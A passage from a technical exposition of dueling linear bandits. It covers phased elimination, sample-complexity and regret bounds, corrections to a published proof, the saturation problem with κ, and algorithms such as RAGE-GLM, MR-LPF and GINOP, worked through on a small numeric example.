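| 1 | 1/2 | (0,0) | 998 | 0.6 | 599 |
| 2 | 1/4 | (0,1) | 4,702 | 0.4 | 1,881 |
| 3 | 1/8 | (1,0) | 10,299 | 0.2 | 2,060 |
| Total | | | about 16,000 | | about 4,540 |

Phase 3 takes 64% of the duels but adds only 45% of the regret, because both of its options are good.

This is the longest run the bounds allow, and a typical run is much shorter. After the 998 duels of phase 1, the standard error of the fitted lead of (1,1) over (0,1) is about 0.07. The true lead is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5, so by a normal approximation (0,1) survives only about once in 100,000 runs. Phase 2 then has one pair to compare, needs 2,351 duels, and almost always removes (1,0). The usual total is therefore about 3,350 duels, with a regret of about 1,070. In about 8% of runs, phase 1 already removes all three inferior options.

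### Thresholds in other versions

Many versions for linear bandits bound the error in each option's own value by ε, the target error of the phase. The error in the difference between two values can then be as large as 2ε, so the threshold has to be 2ε: an option is kept if its fitted value is within 2ε of the highest, as in *On the optimal regret of collaborative personalized linear bandits* (2025). Survivors can have gaps of up to 4ε, which is eight times the next phase's target error of ε/2. *Quantum Multi-Armed Bandits and Linear Bandits* (2026) has the same factor of 8 in its bound on the regret of each query.

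Duels measure differences directly, so a learner can use the threshold ξ and guarantee gaps of at most 2ξ. With a weaker guarantee of 4ξ, each inferior option in the example could last one phase longer, and the slowest run would take about 70,000 duels instead of 16,000.

A single threshold for all pairs is still wasteful, because the design measures some differences more accurately than others. The RAGE algorithm, from *Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits*, compares each lead with the confidence width for that pair. The proof above still works if this width replaces ξ, so a survivor's gap is at most twice the width for its difference from x\*. In phase 1 of the example, the short differences have ‖z‖² = 1 and the diagonals have ‖z‖² = 2. The width for the short differences is therefore 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.354, and phase 1 must remove every option whose difference from (1,1)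 is short and whose gap exceeds 0.707. This removes (0,1), so phase 2 needs only half as many duels.

### Duels needed to find the best option

Let Δ_min be the gap of the runner-up, and let L be the first phase with 2ξ < Δ_min. The learner needs at most L phases. The phase before L had twice the target error and did not meet this condition, so ξ is at least Δ_min/4 in phase L. If L is the first phase and ξ = 1/2 there, this bound still holds as long as no gap exceeds 2.

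Phase ℓ takes at most

d · log(2/δ') / (2κ²) · 4^ℓ

duels, since 1/ξ² = 4^ℓ. The confidence level δ' changes from phase to phase, but its value in phase L gives the largest logarithm. The sum 4 + 16 + … + 4^L is less than (4/3)·4^L, so all the earlier phases together add at most a third to the last one. With 4^L ≤ 16/Δ_min², the total is at most

(32/3) · d · log(2/δ') / (κ²Δ_min²).

If the learner divides δ among the phases as before and bounds only the K − 1 differences that involve x\*, then 2/δ' = 2(K − 1)L(L + 1)/δ. Since L is at most log₂(4/Δ_min), it contributes only a term of order log log(1/Δ_min). The number of duels is therefore of order

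d · log(K/δ) / (κ²Δ_min²),

up to that term. Halving the smallest gap roughly quadruples the total, while going from 1,000 options to a million roughly doubles log K.

With the example's values of δ', the formula gives about 42,900 duels, compared with 16,000 in the table. Most of the difference comes from the formula's use of two dimensions in every phase, although phase 3 has only one. The rest comes mainly from ξ, which is 0.125 in phase 3, whereas the bound allows for a value as small as Δ_min/4 = 0.1.

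The constant also depends on how fast the target error shrinks. A learner that narrowly fails to remove the runner-up in one phase must run another whole phase. If each phase has r times as many duels as the last, this can multiply the total by r, and the earlier phases multiply it by up to r/(r − 1). The product is r²/(r − 1), which is 16/3 for r = 4 and reaches its minimum of 4 at r = 2. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) uses r = 2 for ordinary linear bandits, which means dividing the error by √2 in each phase. The same schedule would reduce the example's slowest run to about 11,400 duels, despite adding a fourth phase.

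Here is how the slowest run changes under several versions of the procedure, each with one change to the basic one.

| Version | Duels |
|---|---|
| Basic procedure | 16,000 |
| Removed options may take part in duels | 14,400 |
| Separate confidence width for each pair | 13,600 |
| Error divided by √2 in each phase | 11,400 |
| κ updated from the survivors | 8,600 |
| Full confidence width of Jun and colleagues | 72,000 |

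Only the last row has a complete proof, because the others leave out the burn-in. If the learner repeats the burn-in in each of the L phases, the sum includes its length L times, which can be far more than all the other terms combined.

### Settling for an option within ε

If any option within ε of the best is acceptable, the learner can stop as soon as ξ ≤ ε and recommend the active option x̂ with the highest fitted utility. The fitted lead of x\* over x̂ cannot be positive, so the true lead is at most ξ. The learner could instead wait until 2ξ ≤ ε, when every surviving option is within ε of the best, but that takes one more phase, and the last phase uses the most comparisons.

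The last phase has ξ > ε/2, so the same geometric sum gives at most

(8/3) · d · log(2/δ') / (κ²ε²)

duels. In the example with ε = 0.5, the learner stops after phase 1 with 998 duels. Waiting for every survivor to qualify could take 5,700.

A learner that knows ε could also skip the earlier phases and run one long phase with ξ = ε. Whether this takes fewer duels depends on the gaps. For ε = 0.1, a single phase takes about 22,100 duels in the example, while elimination takes at most 16,000. But if the top two options were tied and the other gaps stayed large, elimination would go on to a fourth phase and could take nearly 60,000. Elimination helps when the gaps are larger than ε, but the learner usually doesn't know beforehand whether they are.

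### A total that uses all the gaps

The bound d·log(K/δ)/(κ²Δ_min²) uses the full dimension d in every phase, however few options remain. A transductive design, which may use any permitted pair to measure the differences between the remaining options, gives a more precise total.

Let ρ_ℓ be the smallest maximum of ‖z‖² over the survivors' differences that such a design can achieve in phase ℓ. The phase then takes ρ_ℓ · log(2/δ')/(2κ²ξ²) duels. Options that survived the previous phase have gaps of at most twice that phase's target error, which equals 4ξ because ξ, the current target error, is half the previous one. So ρ_ℓ is at most the same quantity computed over all options with gaps up to 4ξ, and summing over the phases bounds the total number of duels. *Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits* proves a total of this form for linear measurements, with the same sets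 of options.

We can interpret the sum by comparing it with the number of duels needed by a planner who knows w\*. For x\* to rank first, this planner only has to make the error in each difference x\* − x smaller than Δ, the gap of x, so larger errors are acceptable when the gap is larger. The best fixed design for this purpose minimises the largest value of ‖x\* − x‖²/Δ² over the other options x. If ψ is this minimum, the planner needs about ψ · log(2/δ')/(2κ²) duels.

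The cost of each phase is within a constant factor of this. Take the planner's design and any option x with a gap of at most 4ξ. By the definition of ψ,

‖x\* − x‖² ≤ ψΔ² ≤ 16ψξ².

The difference between two survivors x and y is the difference between x\* − y and x\* − x. By the triangle inequality, its norm is at most twice the larger of their norms, so ‖x − y‖² ≤ 64ψξ². The learner's own design for the phase is at least as good, which means ρ_ℓ ≤ 64ψξ². The ξ² cancels in the formula for the phase's length, so every phase takes at most

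32ψ · log(2/δ') / κ²

duels, and the total is at most L times that. Not knowing w\* costs a constant factor and a factor of about log(1/Δ_min). The constant of 64 is pessimistic, since the triangle inequality and the allowance for the gaps are rarely tight together.

In the example, ψ is 1/0.4² = 6.25, and the equal split between the two diagonals achieves it. The runner-up differs from (1,1) by z = (0,1), and no design can bring ‖z‖² below 1 for that difference. Options with larger gaps are easier to rule out. The planner needs about 604 duels. A learner could run the same 604 duels without access to w\*, but it could not verify that they were enough, because that depends on the gap of 0.4.

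The general bound can exceed the instance-dependent one by much more than this. *Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits* describes an instance in which the options are the d standard unit vectors and one more vector, (cos α, sin α, 0, …, 0), for a small angle α. The first unit vector is the best, and the extra option is behind it by only about α²/2. The same comparison works for duels if the zero vector is also an option, since a duel against zero then measures a single feature. Take d = 20 and α = 0.1, so that Δ_min ≈ 0.005. Apart from the common factor log(2/δ')/(2κ²), the cost of separating the top two options is:

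- about 800,000 according to d/Δ_min²;
- about 8,000 with a fixed design that spreads the duels over all directions;
- about 400 with a design for the top two alone.

The fixed design is much better than the general bound suggests because the difference between the top two options has a small norm. The adapted design gains another factor of d = 20 because it stops measuring directions that matter only for options already removed.

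### Cumulative regret

For cumulative regret, the learner duels only survivors, whose gaps are at most 4ξ in the current phase. The average gap of the two options in a duel is also at most 4ξ. Multiplying by the length of the phase gives a regret of at most

4ξ · d · log(2/δ') / (2κ²ξ²) = 2d · log(2/δ') / (κ²ξ).

Halving ξ doubles this bound, since the phase has four times as many duels and each contributes half as much. The sum of the bounds over all phases is at most twice the bound for the last phase.

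If the learner finds the best option before the T duels run out, the last phase has ξ ≥ Δ_min/4, and the total regret is at most

16d · log(2/δ') / (κ²Δ_min).

In the example this is about 25,700, well above the 4,540 in the table, but it grows with T only through the choice of δ. Liu, Attias and Roy (2024), in *Causal Bandits*, also use phased elimination to prove problem-dependent bounds for ordinary linear bandits, and they know of no earlier ones.

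When Δ_min is tiny, that bound says little, and a different argument is needed. Suppose the T duels run out during some phase. The last completed phase had at most T duels, so its target error satisfies

ξ ≥ √(d · log(2/δ') / (2κ²T)).

Substituting this into twice the last term bounds the regret of the completed phases by 4√2 · √(dT log(2/δ'))/κ.

For the unfinished phase, let n be its planned length. It has at most the smaller of T and n duels, and the smaller of two numbers is never more than √(Tn). The regret is therefore at most 4ξ√(Tn), in which ξ cancels again, leaving 2√2 · √(dT log(2/δ'))/κ. Altogether, the regret is at most

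8.5 · √(dT log(2/δ')) / κ.

If the confidence bounds fail, the regret can be as large as 2T. With δ = 1/T, such failures add at most 2 to the expected regret, and the logarithm becomes log(KT) up to smaller terms. The result is usually written as √(dT log K)/κ, omitting log T. Lattimore and colleagues obtain √(dT log(KT)) for linear bandits with numerical rewards, so using duels multiplies the bound by 1/κ. The number of duels needed to find the best option scales with 1/κ² instead, because it depends on the square of the accuracy.

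The square-root bound holds for every w\*, so it is weak for any single problem of moderate size. In the example, a learner that always picked options at random would have an average regret of 0.6 per duel, or 0.6T over T duels. With the third phase's value of δ', the bound exceeds 0.6T until T reaches about 130,000, so for smaller T it does not show that elimination beats random guessing. The actual regret stops growing after at most 16,000 duels.

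### Infinitely many options

For a continuous region of options, the learner can run the same procedure on a net with about (3T)^d members. Then log K is about d log(3T), and the bound becomes

√(dT · d log(3T)) / κ = d√(T log(3T)) / κ.

This is of order d√T/κ, up to the logarithm. Lattimore and colleagues use a covering argument to replace their bound with one of order d√(T log T) when K is exponentially large in d. Saha and Asi cite lower bounds of order d√T, so no algorithm can improve on the worst-case rate except in the logarithms and κ.

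In *Homework 2*, a university problem set, Jamieson (2025) asks students to derive this result for linear bandits. The hint is to keep all the original options and use the net only to bound the errors. If x₀ is the member of the net nearest to x, the error for x is the error for x₀ plus (x − x₀)·(ŵ − w\*). The last term is small if the net is fine and ŵ is not too far from w\*. This avoids the loss of utility from replacing options, but the learner still has to find an optimal design over infinitely many options.

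The union bound over the net treats each member as a separate source of error, even though neighbouring members have almost identical errors. Katz-Samuels, Jain and colleagues replace an explicit union bound over the options with results on the largest value of a family of random variables, so the number of samples depends on how the options are arranged in space. This can greatly reduce the number needed when many options are close together.

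### Checking the proof of Saha and Asi

Theorem 3 of Saha and Asi gives a regret bound for duels which, without its privacy term, is of order d√T/κ up to logarithms, the same as above. Their proof takes the same approach, but several steps do not hold as printed, and most of these matter to anyone implementing the algorithm or adapting the proof.

The learner chooses duels so that ‖x − y‖ is small for every pair of active options, but the corollary claims that the error in each option's own utility, x·(ŵ − w\*), is at most ξ. This bound can fail unless the zero vector is one of the active options.

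If the example is shrunk to a tenth of its size and moved away from the origin, the options become (0.6, 0.6), (0.7, 0.6), (0.6, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.7). The optimal design still divides the duels between the diagonals, and V(λ) is now 0.01 times the identity. The largest ‖z‖² among the differences is 2, as the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem requires, but for the option (0.7, 0.7) it is 98. The error in that option's utility can therefore be seven times what the corollary allows.

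This is a gap in the proof. No argument about single options can close it, because duels carry no information about a shift common to all utilities. But elimination uses only differences in utility, and the confidence lemma holds for any fixed vector, so one can apply it to x\* − x instead and take the union bound over those differences. *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2020) already eliminates options using estimated score differences in a related problem.

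**The elimination lemma is off by a factor of two.** Saha and Asi's rule removes an option when its fitted utility is more than 2ξ below another's. They state that this removes any option x whose true utility is more than 2ξ below that of x\*, but their inequalities show only that x\* has a higher fitted utility than x, not that it leads by more than 2ξ. Each fitted utility can be off by up to ξ, so the lead is certain to exceed 2ξ only if the true gap exceeds 4ξ.

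In the first phase of the example, (0,0) has a gap of 1.2 and 2ξ is 1. The two errors could reduce the fitted lead of (1,1) over (0,0) to 0.2, so (0,0) could survive. Bounding differences helps here too, because survivors then have gaps of at most 3ξ with the printed threshold of 2ξ, and the lemma is true as stated with a threshold of ξ.

The regret sum is also missing a factor of 2. It counts 4ξ for each duel, but Saha and Asi define regret as the sum of the two options' gaps, so even their own bound on the gaps would give 8ξ. These errors change the constants but not the order of the result.

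The printed algorithm defines the set of difference vectors for each phase using all the original options and finds an optimal design on that set, but then keeps only the pairs whose two members are both still active. Taken literally, this would ruin the design. After phase 1 of the example, the optimal design for all four options is still the two diagonals, but (1,1) v (0,0) is no longer available. Apart from the burn-in, the learner would spend all of phase 2 on (1,0) v (0,1), and could not learn from those comparisons whether (1,1) is better than (1,0).

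The problem here is almost certainly a missing subscript on the set of options. The set of differences is numbered by phase, which would be pointless if it never changed, and the later proof takes the maximum over the active options. Reading the definition as "all differences between active options" fixes the problem. Allowing removed options back into the main duels would be wrong, because the regret sum relies on both options in a duel being nearly as good as the best.

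**The claim about the burn-in relies on the wrong maximum.** To meet the burn-in condition, Saha and Asi claim that λ_min of V(λ) equals 1/d for the design λ on the full set of options. They argue that 1/λ_min is the largest ‖u‖²_{V(λ)⁻¹} over all vectors u in the unit ball, and that this maximum is d by the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem. But the theorem gives the maximum over the difference vectors, which may not fill the unit ball or stay inside it. In the original example, λ_min is 1, which is better than the claimed 1/2. In the shrunken version, it is 0.01, fifty times smaller than claimed.

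This is also a gap, because the theorem is meant to cover any set of options in the unit ball. One repair is to compute λ_min from the design before the phase starts and use the general burn-in formula in the paper's appendix. For the shrunken example, that would make the main part of the burn-in fifty times as long.

A better approach is to change coordinates, replacing each difference vector z by V(λ)^(−1/2) z/√d and transforming the weights so that every utility difference stays the same. By the theorem, every new difference vector has length at most 1. The new design matrix is the identity divided by d, so λ_min is exactly 1/d, as claimed. The duels do not change, and neither does the confidence bound, because the V⁻¹ norm of z does not depend on the coordinates.

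The minimum slope κ does need a new definition, because the proof requires it to be a minimum over all weight vectors within distance 1 of the true one in the new coordinates. Moving the weights that far changes a utility difference by at most 1. If true differences can be as large as 2, κ must be the minimum over differences up to 3, which is 0.045. This is better than the 0.0177 from the algorithm's own definition.

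The theorem defines κ differently, using vectors of length up to 1 instead of 2, which gives 0.105. That value is too large because the proof applies κ to differences between options, and two options in the unit ball can be a distance 2 apart.

**The burn-in is missing from the final bound.** The burn-in duels in each phase can involve options removed long ago, so their regret can be large even when ξ is small. One line of the regret sum nevertheless treats their regret as proportional to ξ. The next line replaces this with the burn-in length times the number of phases, which is large enough to cover it. The theorem then omits this term, although the burn-in length is of order d³/κ⁴, up to logarithmic factors.

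The privacy term, of order d⁶/κ for a fixed level of privacy, can be large enough to cover the omission when d is large and κ is not too small. Without privacy, the bound needs an extra term of order d³/κ⁴ times logarithms. The extra term doesn't change the growth in T, but with 20 features and κ = 0.157, d√T/κ exceeds d³/κ⁴ only after about ten billion duels.

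## When one option almost always wins

Suppose utilities range from −5 to 5. The best option then leads the worst by 10 and loses to it about once in 22,000 duels. If the lead were 8, the best option would lose about once in 3,000 duels. A learner that sees the best option win 100 duels out of 100 can barely tell these cases apart, even though the leads differ by 2 units of utility, more than the whole range of the running example. This problem is called saturation. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fitted model can be badly wrong about such a difference in utility and still predict almost the same answers as the true model, so further answers do little to correct it.

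Lopsided duels show which option is better. If two options were equally good, the chance of a given one winning 20 duels out of 20 would be about one in a million. Elimination needs only the order of two options, so the worse option in a lopsided pair should be easy to eliminate. But the κ-based bounds are very large here, because they are derived as if every duel were as uninformative as the most lopsided one.

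If u is the largest utility difference, then 1/κ = 2 + e^u + e^(−u). For utilities between −5 and 5, 1/κ is about 22,028. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025) use this figure in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* to show how serious the problem is. Widening the range to [−6, 6] multiplies 1/κ by about 7.4. With κ = 1/22,028, the first phase of the example would grow from 998 duels to about 12 billion under the leading-term formula.

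One remedy is to use the slope of each duel in both the confidence bound and the designs. The other is to rely on elimination, which leaves only closely matched options to compare.

### A confidence width without κ

The κ-based proof splits the error in a fitted difference into a leading term and a remainder, then replaces every slope with κ. Jun and colleagues keep the split but use the true slopes. Unless stated otherwise, norms in this section are taken with respect to H⁻¹, where H is the Fisher matrix.

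The leading term is Σ c_t ν_t, with c_t = zᵀH⁻¹z_t. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of each noise ν_t, which is 1 even when the variance is 0.0000454. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance, which equals the slope σ'(w\*·z_t). The variance of the whole sum is therefore

Σ c_t² σ'(w\*·z_t) = zᵀH⁻¹HH⁻¹z = ‖z‖².

One H cancels, and κ never appears. To turn the variance into a bound, take any number φ > 0 for which φ|c_t| ≤ 1 in every duel. The expected value of exp(φ Σ c_t ν_t − φ²‖z‖²) is then at most 1, so by Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ',

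Σ c_t ν_t ≤ φ‖z‖² + log(1/δ')/φ.

The best choice is φ = √log(1/δ')/‖z‖, which gives 2‖z‖√log(1/δ'). Sometimes this φ is larger than the condition permits, and the bound needs a correction. Let h be the largest norm of any difference vector that the learner duels. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |c_t| ≤ h‖z‖, and allowing for errors in both directions gives

|zᵀH⁻¹S| ≤ 2‖z‖√log(2/δ') + h‖z‖ log(2/δ').

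To bound the remainder, the proof uses the logistic function's self-concordance, |σ''(u)| ≤ σ'(u), which follows from σ'' = σ'(1 − 2σ). This means that changing u by D changes the slope σ'(u) by a factor of at most e^D. At u = 10, an error of 0.6 can change the slope by a factor of at most 1.82. The older proof allows an absolute change of up to 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, which is about 3,300 times the slope at u = 10.

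Let D be the largest error |z_t·(ŵ − w\*)| among the difference vectors that the learner duels. If D ≤ 3/5, self-concordance gives

|remainder| ≤ D · ‖z‖ · ‖S‖.

The size of the summed noise, ‖S‖, is of order √(d + log(1/δ')). The proof uses the same net argument as before, but with Bernstein's inequality.

This bound contains D, which is itself unknown. Jun and colleagues get around this by applying the whole bound to the duelled vectors themselves. Their norms are at most h, so

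D ≤ 2h√log(2/δ') + h² log(2/δ') + h‖S‖D.

D now appears on both sides, which is why they call this an implicit inequality. The burn-in condition ensures that h‖S‖ ≤ 3/8. Moving the last term to the left then gives

D ≤ (8/5) · (2h√log(2/δ') + h² log(2/δ')).

The proof still has to show that D ≤ 3/5. Self-concordance implies that H + E is at least H/(1 + D), which leads to the cruder inequality D ≤ (1 + D)h‖S‖. With h‖S‖ ≤ 3/8, this gives D ≤ 3/5.

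Substituting the bound on D into the remainder gives at most 1.3‖z‖√log(2/δ'). The correction to the leading term adds 0.17 of the same unit and the main part adds 2, for a total just under 3.5. The proof has used one bound for z, one for ‖S‖ and one for each of the m distinct vectors that the learner duels. Dividing the failure probability among them gives the final width,

|z·(ŵ − w\*)| ≤ 3.5‖z‖√log(2(2 + m)/δ').

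This is the large-sample standard error, up to the constant and the logarithm. The burn-in condition is also weaker, since λ_min(V) of order d/κ is enough, while the older proof needs d²/κ⁴. Jun and colleagues also describe a case where the burn-in needs only polynomially many samples in ‖w\*‖, although 1/κ is exponential in ‖w\*‖.

H depends on the unknown w\*, but under the same conditions, replacing w\* with ŵ in H changes every norm by a factor of at most √2.2. Someone with a fixed batch of answers can therefore compute a valid width from the fitted model by using 5.2 instead of 3.5.

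### Designs weighted by slope

Because the width depends on H, the design should minimise norms for the inverse of

H(λ) = Σ λ(z) σ'(w\*·z) z zᵀ.

Suppose the first weight in the example is 5 instead of 0.8. The runner-up is still (1,0), with a gap of 0.4, but (0,0) and (0,1) now lose to (1,1) more than 99% of the time. The table shows the squared standard error of the estimated difference between (1,1) and (1,0), multiplied by the number of duels.

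| Design | Every slope 1/4 | w\* = (0.8, 0.4) | w\* = (5, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) v (1,0) only | 4 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| The two diagonals, half each | 4 | 4.9 | 162 |
| (1,1) and (1,0) each v (0,0), half each | 16 | 20.6 | 748 |

With a first weight of 5, the diagonals need 39 times as many duels as direct comparison to measure this difference equally well. If every duel had the same slope, they would need no more. Comparing both finalists with the weak baseline (0,0) takes 180 times as many duels as direct comparison, because both finalists nearly always win. Jun and colleagues make the same point with two options of utility r and r − ε. A learner that can only measure each option separately needs about e^r/ε² samples. If it can also compare them directly, the main term in the number of samples falls to about 1/ε².

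The Frank–Wolfe algorithm still works if the program first multiplies every difference vector z by √σ'(w·z), where w is its current estimate of the weights. If w is accurate, the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem then guarantees that σ'(w\*·z)‖z‖² ≤ d for every permitted pair, where ‖z‖² = zᵀH(λ)⁻¹z. For closely matched pairs, ‖z‖² is at most about 4d. The size of the utility difference in a lopsided pair can remain much more uncertain, but that usually matters less because it is clear which option is better. A learner that only needs the differences between surviving options can instead minimise the largest norm among those differences, as in a transductive design.

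Slopes also limit the advantage of long difference vectors. Stretching a vector by a factor t would multiply the information in a duel by t² if the slope stayed the same, but the larger utility difference lowers the slope. Along a single direction, the information about the weights is proportional to u²σ'(u), where u is the utility difference. This is largest at u ≈ 2.4, where the better option wins 92% of the time. A duel at u = 0.4 provides about an eleventh as much information, and one at u = 10 about a hundredth. Removed options can therefore still be useful opponents, as long as they win occasionally.

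### RAGE-GLM

The learner can't weight a design by slope exactly without the weights it is trying to estimate. RAGE-GLM, the algorithm of Jun and colleagues, instead uses the fitted weights from the previous phase. It extends RAGE, the phased algorithm for linear measurements, to logistic answers.

1. **Burn-in.** The learner computes a G-optimal design over all permitted pairs, ignoring slopes. It runs enough duels to bring the error in every permitted pair's utility difference below 1, and fits weights ŵ₀.
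2. **Design.** In phase ℓ, it computes slopes from ŵ_(ℓ−1) and chooses the design that minimises the larger of two numbers. One is 3.5² · 4^ℓ times the largest ‖z‖² over the survivors' differences, which controls accuracy. The other is γ times the largest ‖z‖² over all permitted pairs, which keeps the confidence bound valid. (As before, γ is d plus a logarithm.)
3. **Duels.** It multiplies the minimum by 3(1 + ε) log(1/δ_ℓ), where δ_ℓ is this phase's failure probability for one bound, and runs that many duels. The factor 3 allows for errors of up to 1 in the utility differences behind the slopes, and 1 + ε allows for rounding.
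4. **Fit and elimination.** It fits new weights to this phase's answers alone and removes every option whose fitted utility is at least 2^(−ℓ) below the highest. If more than one option remains, it returns to step 2.

To state the sample-complexity theorem, let P be the number of permitted pairs. Let β_ℓ be the smallest value that any design can achieve for the larger of

- 4^ℓ times the largest ‖x − y‖² over options whose gaps are at most a fixed multiple of ξ;
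- γ times the largest ‖z‖² over all permitted pairs.

Here the norms use the true weights. Leaving out rounding, the total number of duels is at most a constant times

Σ β_ℓ log(max(K, P)ℓ²/δ) + dγ log(P/δ)/κ,

with the sum running over about log₂(2/Δ_min) phases.

When Δ_min is small, the accuracy requirement dominates the late phases. Jun and colleagues show that, apart from logarithms, this part of the total is at most the smallest achievable value of the largest ‖x\* − x‖²/Δ². This value has the same form as ψ, the sample complexity for a planner who knows the weights, except that uncertainty is measured with the true slopes. The earlier bound multiplied ψ by 1/κ², a factor that RAGE-GLM avoids.

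The burn-in still adds a term of order 1/κ. With w\* = (5, 0.4), the burn-in would take about 99,000 duels even if κ were known exactly, compared with 2,800 in the original example. The validity requirement in step 2 can also require duels on lopsided pairs in every phase. A variant called RAGE-GLM-2 drops this requirement by using a confidence bound designed for adaptive queries, but it keeps the initial burn-in, and the number of duels it needs grows faster with d and the length of w\*. A lower bound in the next section shows that, for some problems, the number of duels must grow with 1/κ.

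Jun and colleagues tested RAGE-GLM in simulations with shoes. They reduced 960 image features to 25. For each of four attributes, the learner had about 3,000 shoes to choose from and could run duels on 5,000 randomly chosen pairs. The baseline computed one slope-weighted design after the burn-in and never changed it.

To find the most "open" shoe, where the smallest gap was about 0.0001, RAGE-GLM needed 92 million simulated duels and the baseline needed 269 million. For comfort, RAGE-GLM needed 4.6 million and the baseline 8.5 million. The other two attributes needed only the burn-in. κ was around 0.1 for all four attributes, so even in the most lopsided pair the better shoe won only about 89% of the time. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how RAGE-GLM performs under saturation, though it does show the benefit of updating the design in each phase.

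Jun and colleagues also tried an earlier algorithm by Kazerouni and Wein, whose bound is proportional to 1/κ² and to the number of arms. It did not finish on any of their problems.

### Elimination leaves closely matched pairs

As options drop out, the slopes of the duels between the remaining options rise towards 1/4. This is why updating κ after each phase cut the example's slowest run from 16,000 duels to 8,600. Kayal and colleagues use the same effect to try to remove 1/κ from the leading term of a regret bound.

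They also go beyond utilities that are linear in the known features. Their utility function can be any function of bounded norm in the space defined by a kernel, which is a formula for how similar two options are. This amounts to a linear utility on a possibly infinite list of derived features, so the number of dimensions d no longer measures the difficulty. Its place is taken by the maximum information gain,

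Γ(T) = the largest value of ½ log det(I + M/λ),

where M is the matrix of kernel values for T pairs and λ is here a regularisation constant instead of a design. For linear utilities, Γ(T) is of order d log T.

The MR-LPF algorithm divides a budget of T duels into rounds. The first round has √T duels, and each later round has √(NT), where N is the length of the previous round. With T = 10,000, the lengths are 100, 1,000, 3,163 and 5,625, and a final round uses the remaining 112 duels. Each duel compares the two remaining options whose utility difference is most uncertain. Within a round, that uncertainty depends on which pairs have been compared but not on which option won, so the data form a fixed design. At the end of the round, the algorithm fits the utilities and removes any option that is likely to have a less than even chance against at least one other remaining option.

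These lengths balance the regret across rounds. After a round of N duels, the error in the survivors' win probabilities is of order √(Γ/N). The next round has √(NT) duels, so its regret is of order √(ΓT) whatever N is. Kayal and colleagues measure regret in win probability, so each duel adds at most ½ and the first round adds at most ½√T.

In the proof, 1/κ matters only in the first round. If that round is long enough, every pair of survivors has a win probability between 1/4 and 3/4. All slopes between survivors are then at least 3/16, so the later rounds can replace 1/κ with 16/3, rounded up to 6 in the proof. The stated regret bound is of order √(ΓT log(K/δ)), up to further logarithms, with no factor of 1/κ.

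This result holds only when T is above a threshold that depends strongly on κ. The first round has √T duels, and for linear utilities it needs on the order of 1/κ² duels to bring all the win probabilities into the required range. T must therefore be at least of order 1/κ⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. With utilities between −5 and 5, the paper's condition on T requires more than 10¹⁹ duels.

The proof also has a gap. Regret in round 2 depends on how accurately round 1 measured the surviving options, and round 1 has to use the full value of 1/κ. When the proof adds up the rounds, it uses 6 there too, instead of 1/κ. With the correct value, round 2 contributes a term of order √(ΓT)/κ, so the leading term still contains 1/κ.

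One way to close the gap is to add a preliminary round just long enough to bring the surviving options' win probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4. For linear utilities, its length is of order 1/κ², up to logarithmic factors, and hardly depends on T. Every later round can then use 6, so the leading term no longer contains κ. The preliminary round adds regret of order 1/κ², which can still be very large.

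Kayal and colleagues compared MR-LPF with MaxMinLCB, which chooses each pair using all earlier answers. They tested both on three functions drawn from kernel spaces, a standard test function with many local peaks, and a simulation based on Yelp reviews. The Yelp options were 275 restaurants in Philadelphia, each described by 32 numbers computed from the text of its reviews. The utilities were one user's ratings, rescaled to between −3 and 3, with missing ratings estimated. Over 60 runs of each experiment, MR-LPF had lower average regret than MaxMinLCB on every problem.

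None of these experiments used the confidence widths from the theorem. On the Yelp data, Kayal and colleagues tuned the width multiplier separately for each algorithm and chose 0.1 for MR-LPF, whereas the theorem would require at least 9 with the same settings and δ = 0.05. Phased elimination can therefore work well with much narrower widths than the theorem requires, but the guarantee does not apply at those widths.

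### Other classes of utility functions

Two papers from 2026 obtain similar bounds without eliminating options. They cover very general classes of utility functions, including neural networks.

*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* introduces an algorithm called GINOP. Before each duel, it fits a utility function f̂ to all earlier answers and chooses the pair (x, y) that maximises

f̂(x) + f̂(y) + ω(x, y).

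Here ω(x, y) is the largest disagreement about the difference between x and y among all utility functions that fit the data nearly as well as f̂. The first two terms favour good options, and ω favours pairs whose difference is still uncertain. Since ω(x, x) = 0, the algorithm is unlikely to compare an option with itself until the uncertainty is small.

The bound measures the difficulty of a class of functions by its eluder dimension. Roughly, this is the length of the longest sequence of duels in which each new duel can reveal an error that the earlier ones left undetected. The paper's version weights each new error by the slope at the true utility difference, because a standard eluder dimension grows with 1/κ. For linear utilities, the regret is of order

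d√T + d³/κ,

up to logarithms.

To see why κ appears only in the second term, note that the regret of each duel is at most ω. If both options in a duel are nearly as good as the best, their utility difference is small and the slope is close to 1/4. Low regret therefore makes the duels more informative, which in turn keeps later regret low. The proof turns this into an inequality for the total regret R,

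R ≤ a + b√R,

where a is of order d√T and b² is of order d³/κ. It follows that R ≤ 2a + b². The best option against itself has a slope of exactly 1/4, which is why the paper concludes that preferences can be as informative as direct rewards.

For realistic numbers of duels, the second term can still dominate. With 20 features and utilities between −5 and 5, it exceeds d√T until T reaches about 80 trillion, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 20 features and the κ of the running example, it exceeds d√T only until T reaches about 6.5 million.

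The paper's experiments used 30 options and 2,000 duels, with results averaged over 20 runs. On linear utilities, GINOP had lower cumulative regret than Saha's algorithm and two others. On a cosine-shaped utility, it had lower cumulative regret than two algorithms based on neural networks. With kernel utilities, MR-LPF performed about as well as GINOP, while two methods whose widths depend on κ did worse.

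Zhang and colleagues allow the available information to change from one duel to the next, as when each duel concerns a new prompt. Their algorithm, SI-CDB, picks one option a by taking the highest fitted utility. It then considers every utility function r that fits the data nearly as well as the fitted function f̂, and chooses an opponent b and a function r together to maximise

2r(b) − f̂(b) − 2r(a).

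With these coefficients, the regret of a duel (here the sum of the two options' gaps) is at most e₁ + 2e₂, where e₁ is the error of f̂ on the difference between a and b, and e₂ is the error of the chosen r on the same difference. If both errors are at most v, the regret is at most 3v, so the true utility difference is at most 3v and the slope cannot be small. Duels with larger errors may be saturated, but the proof shows there cannot be many of them.

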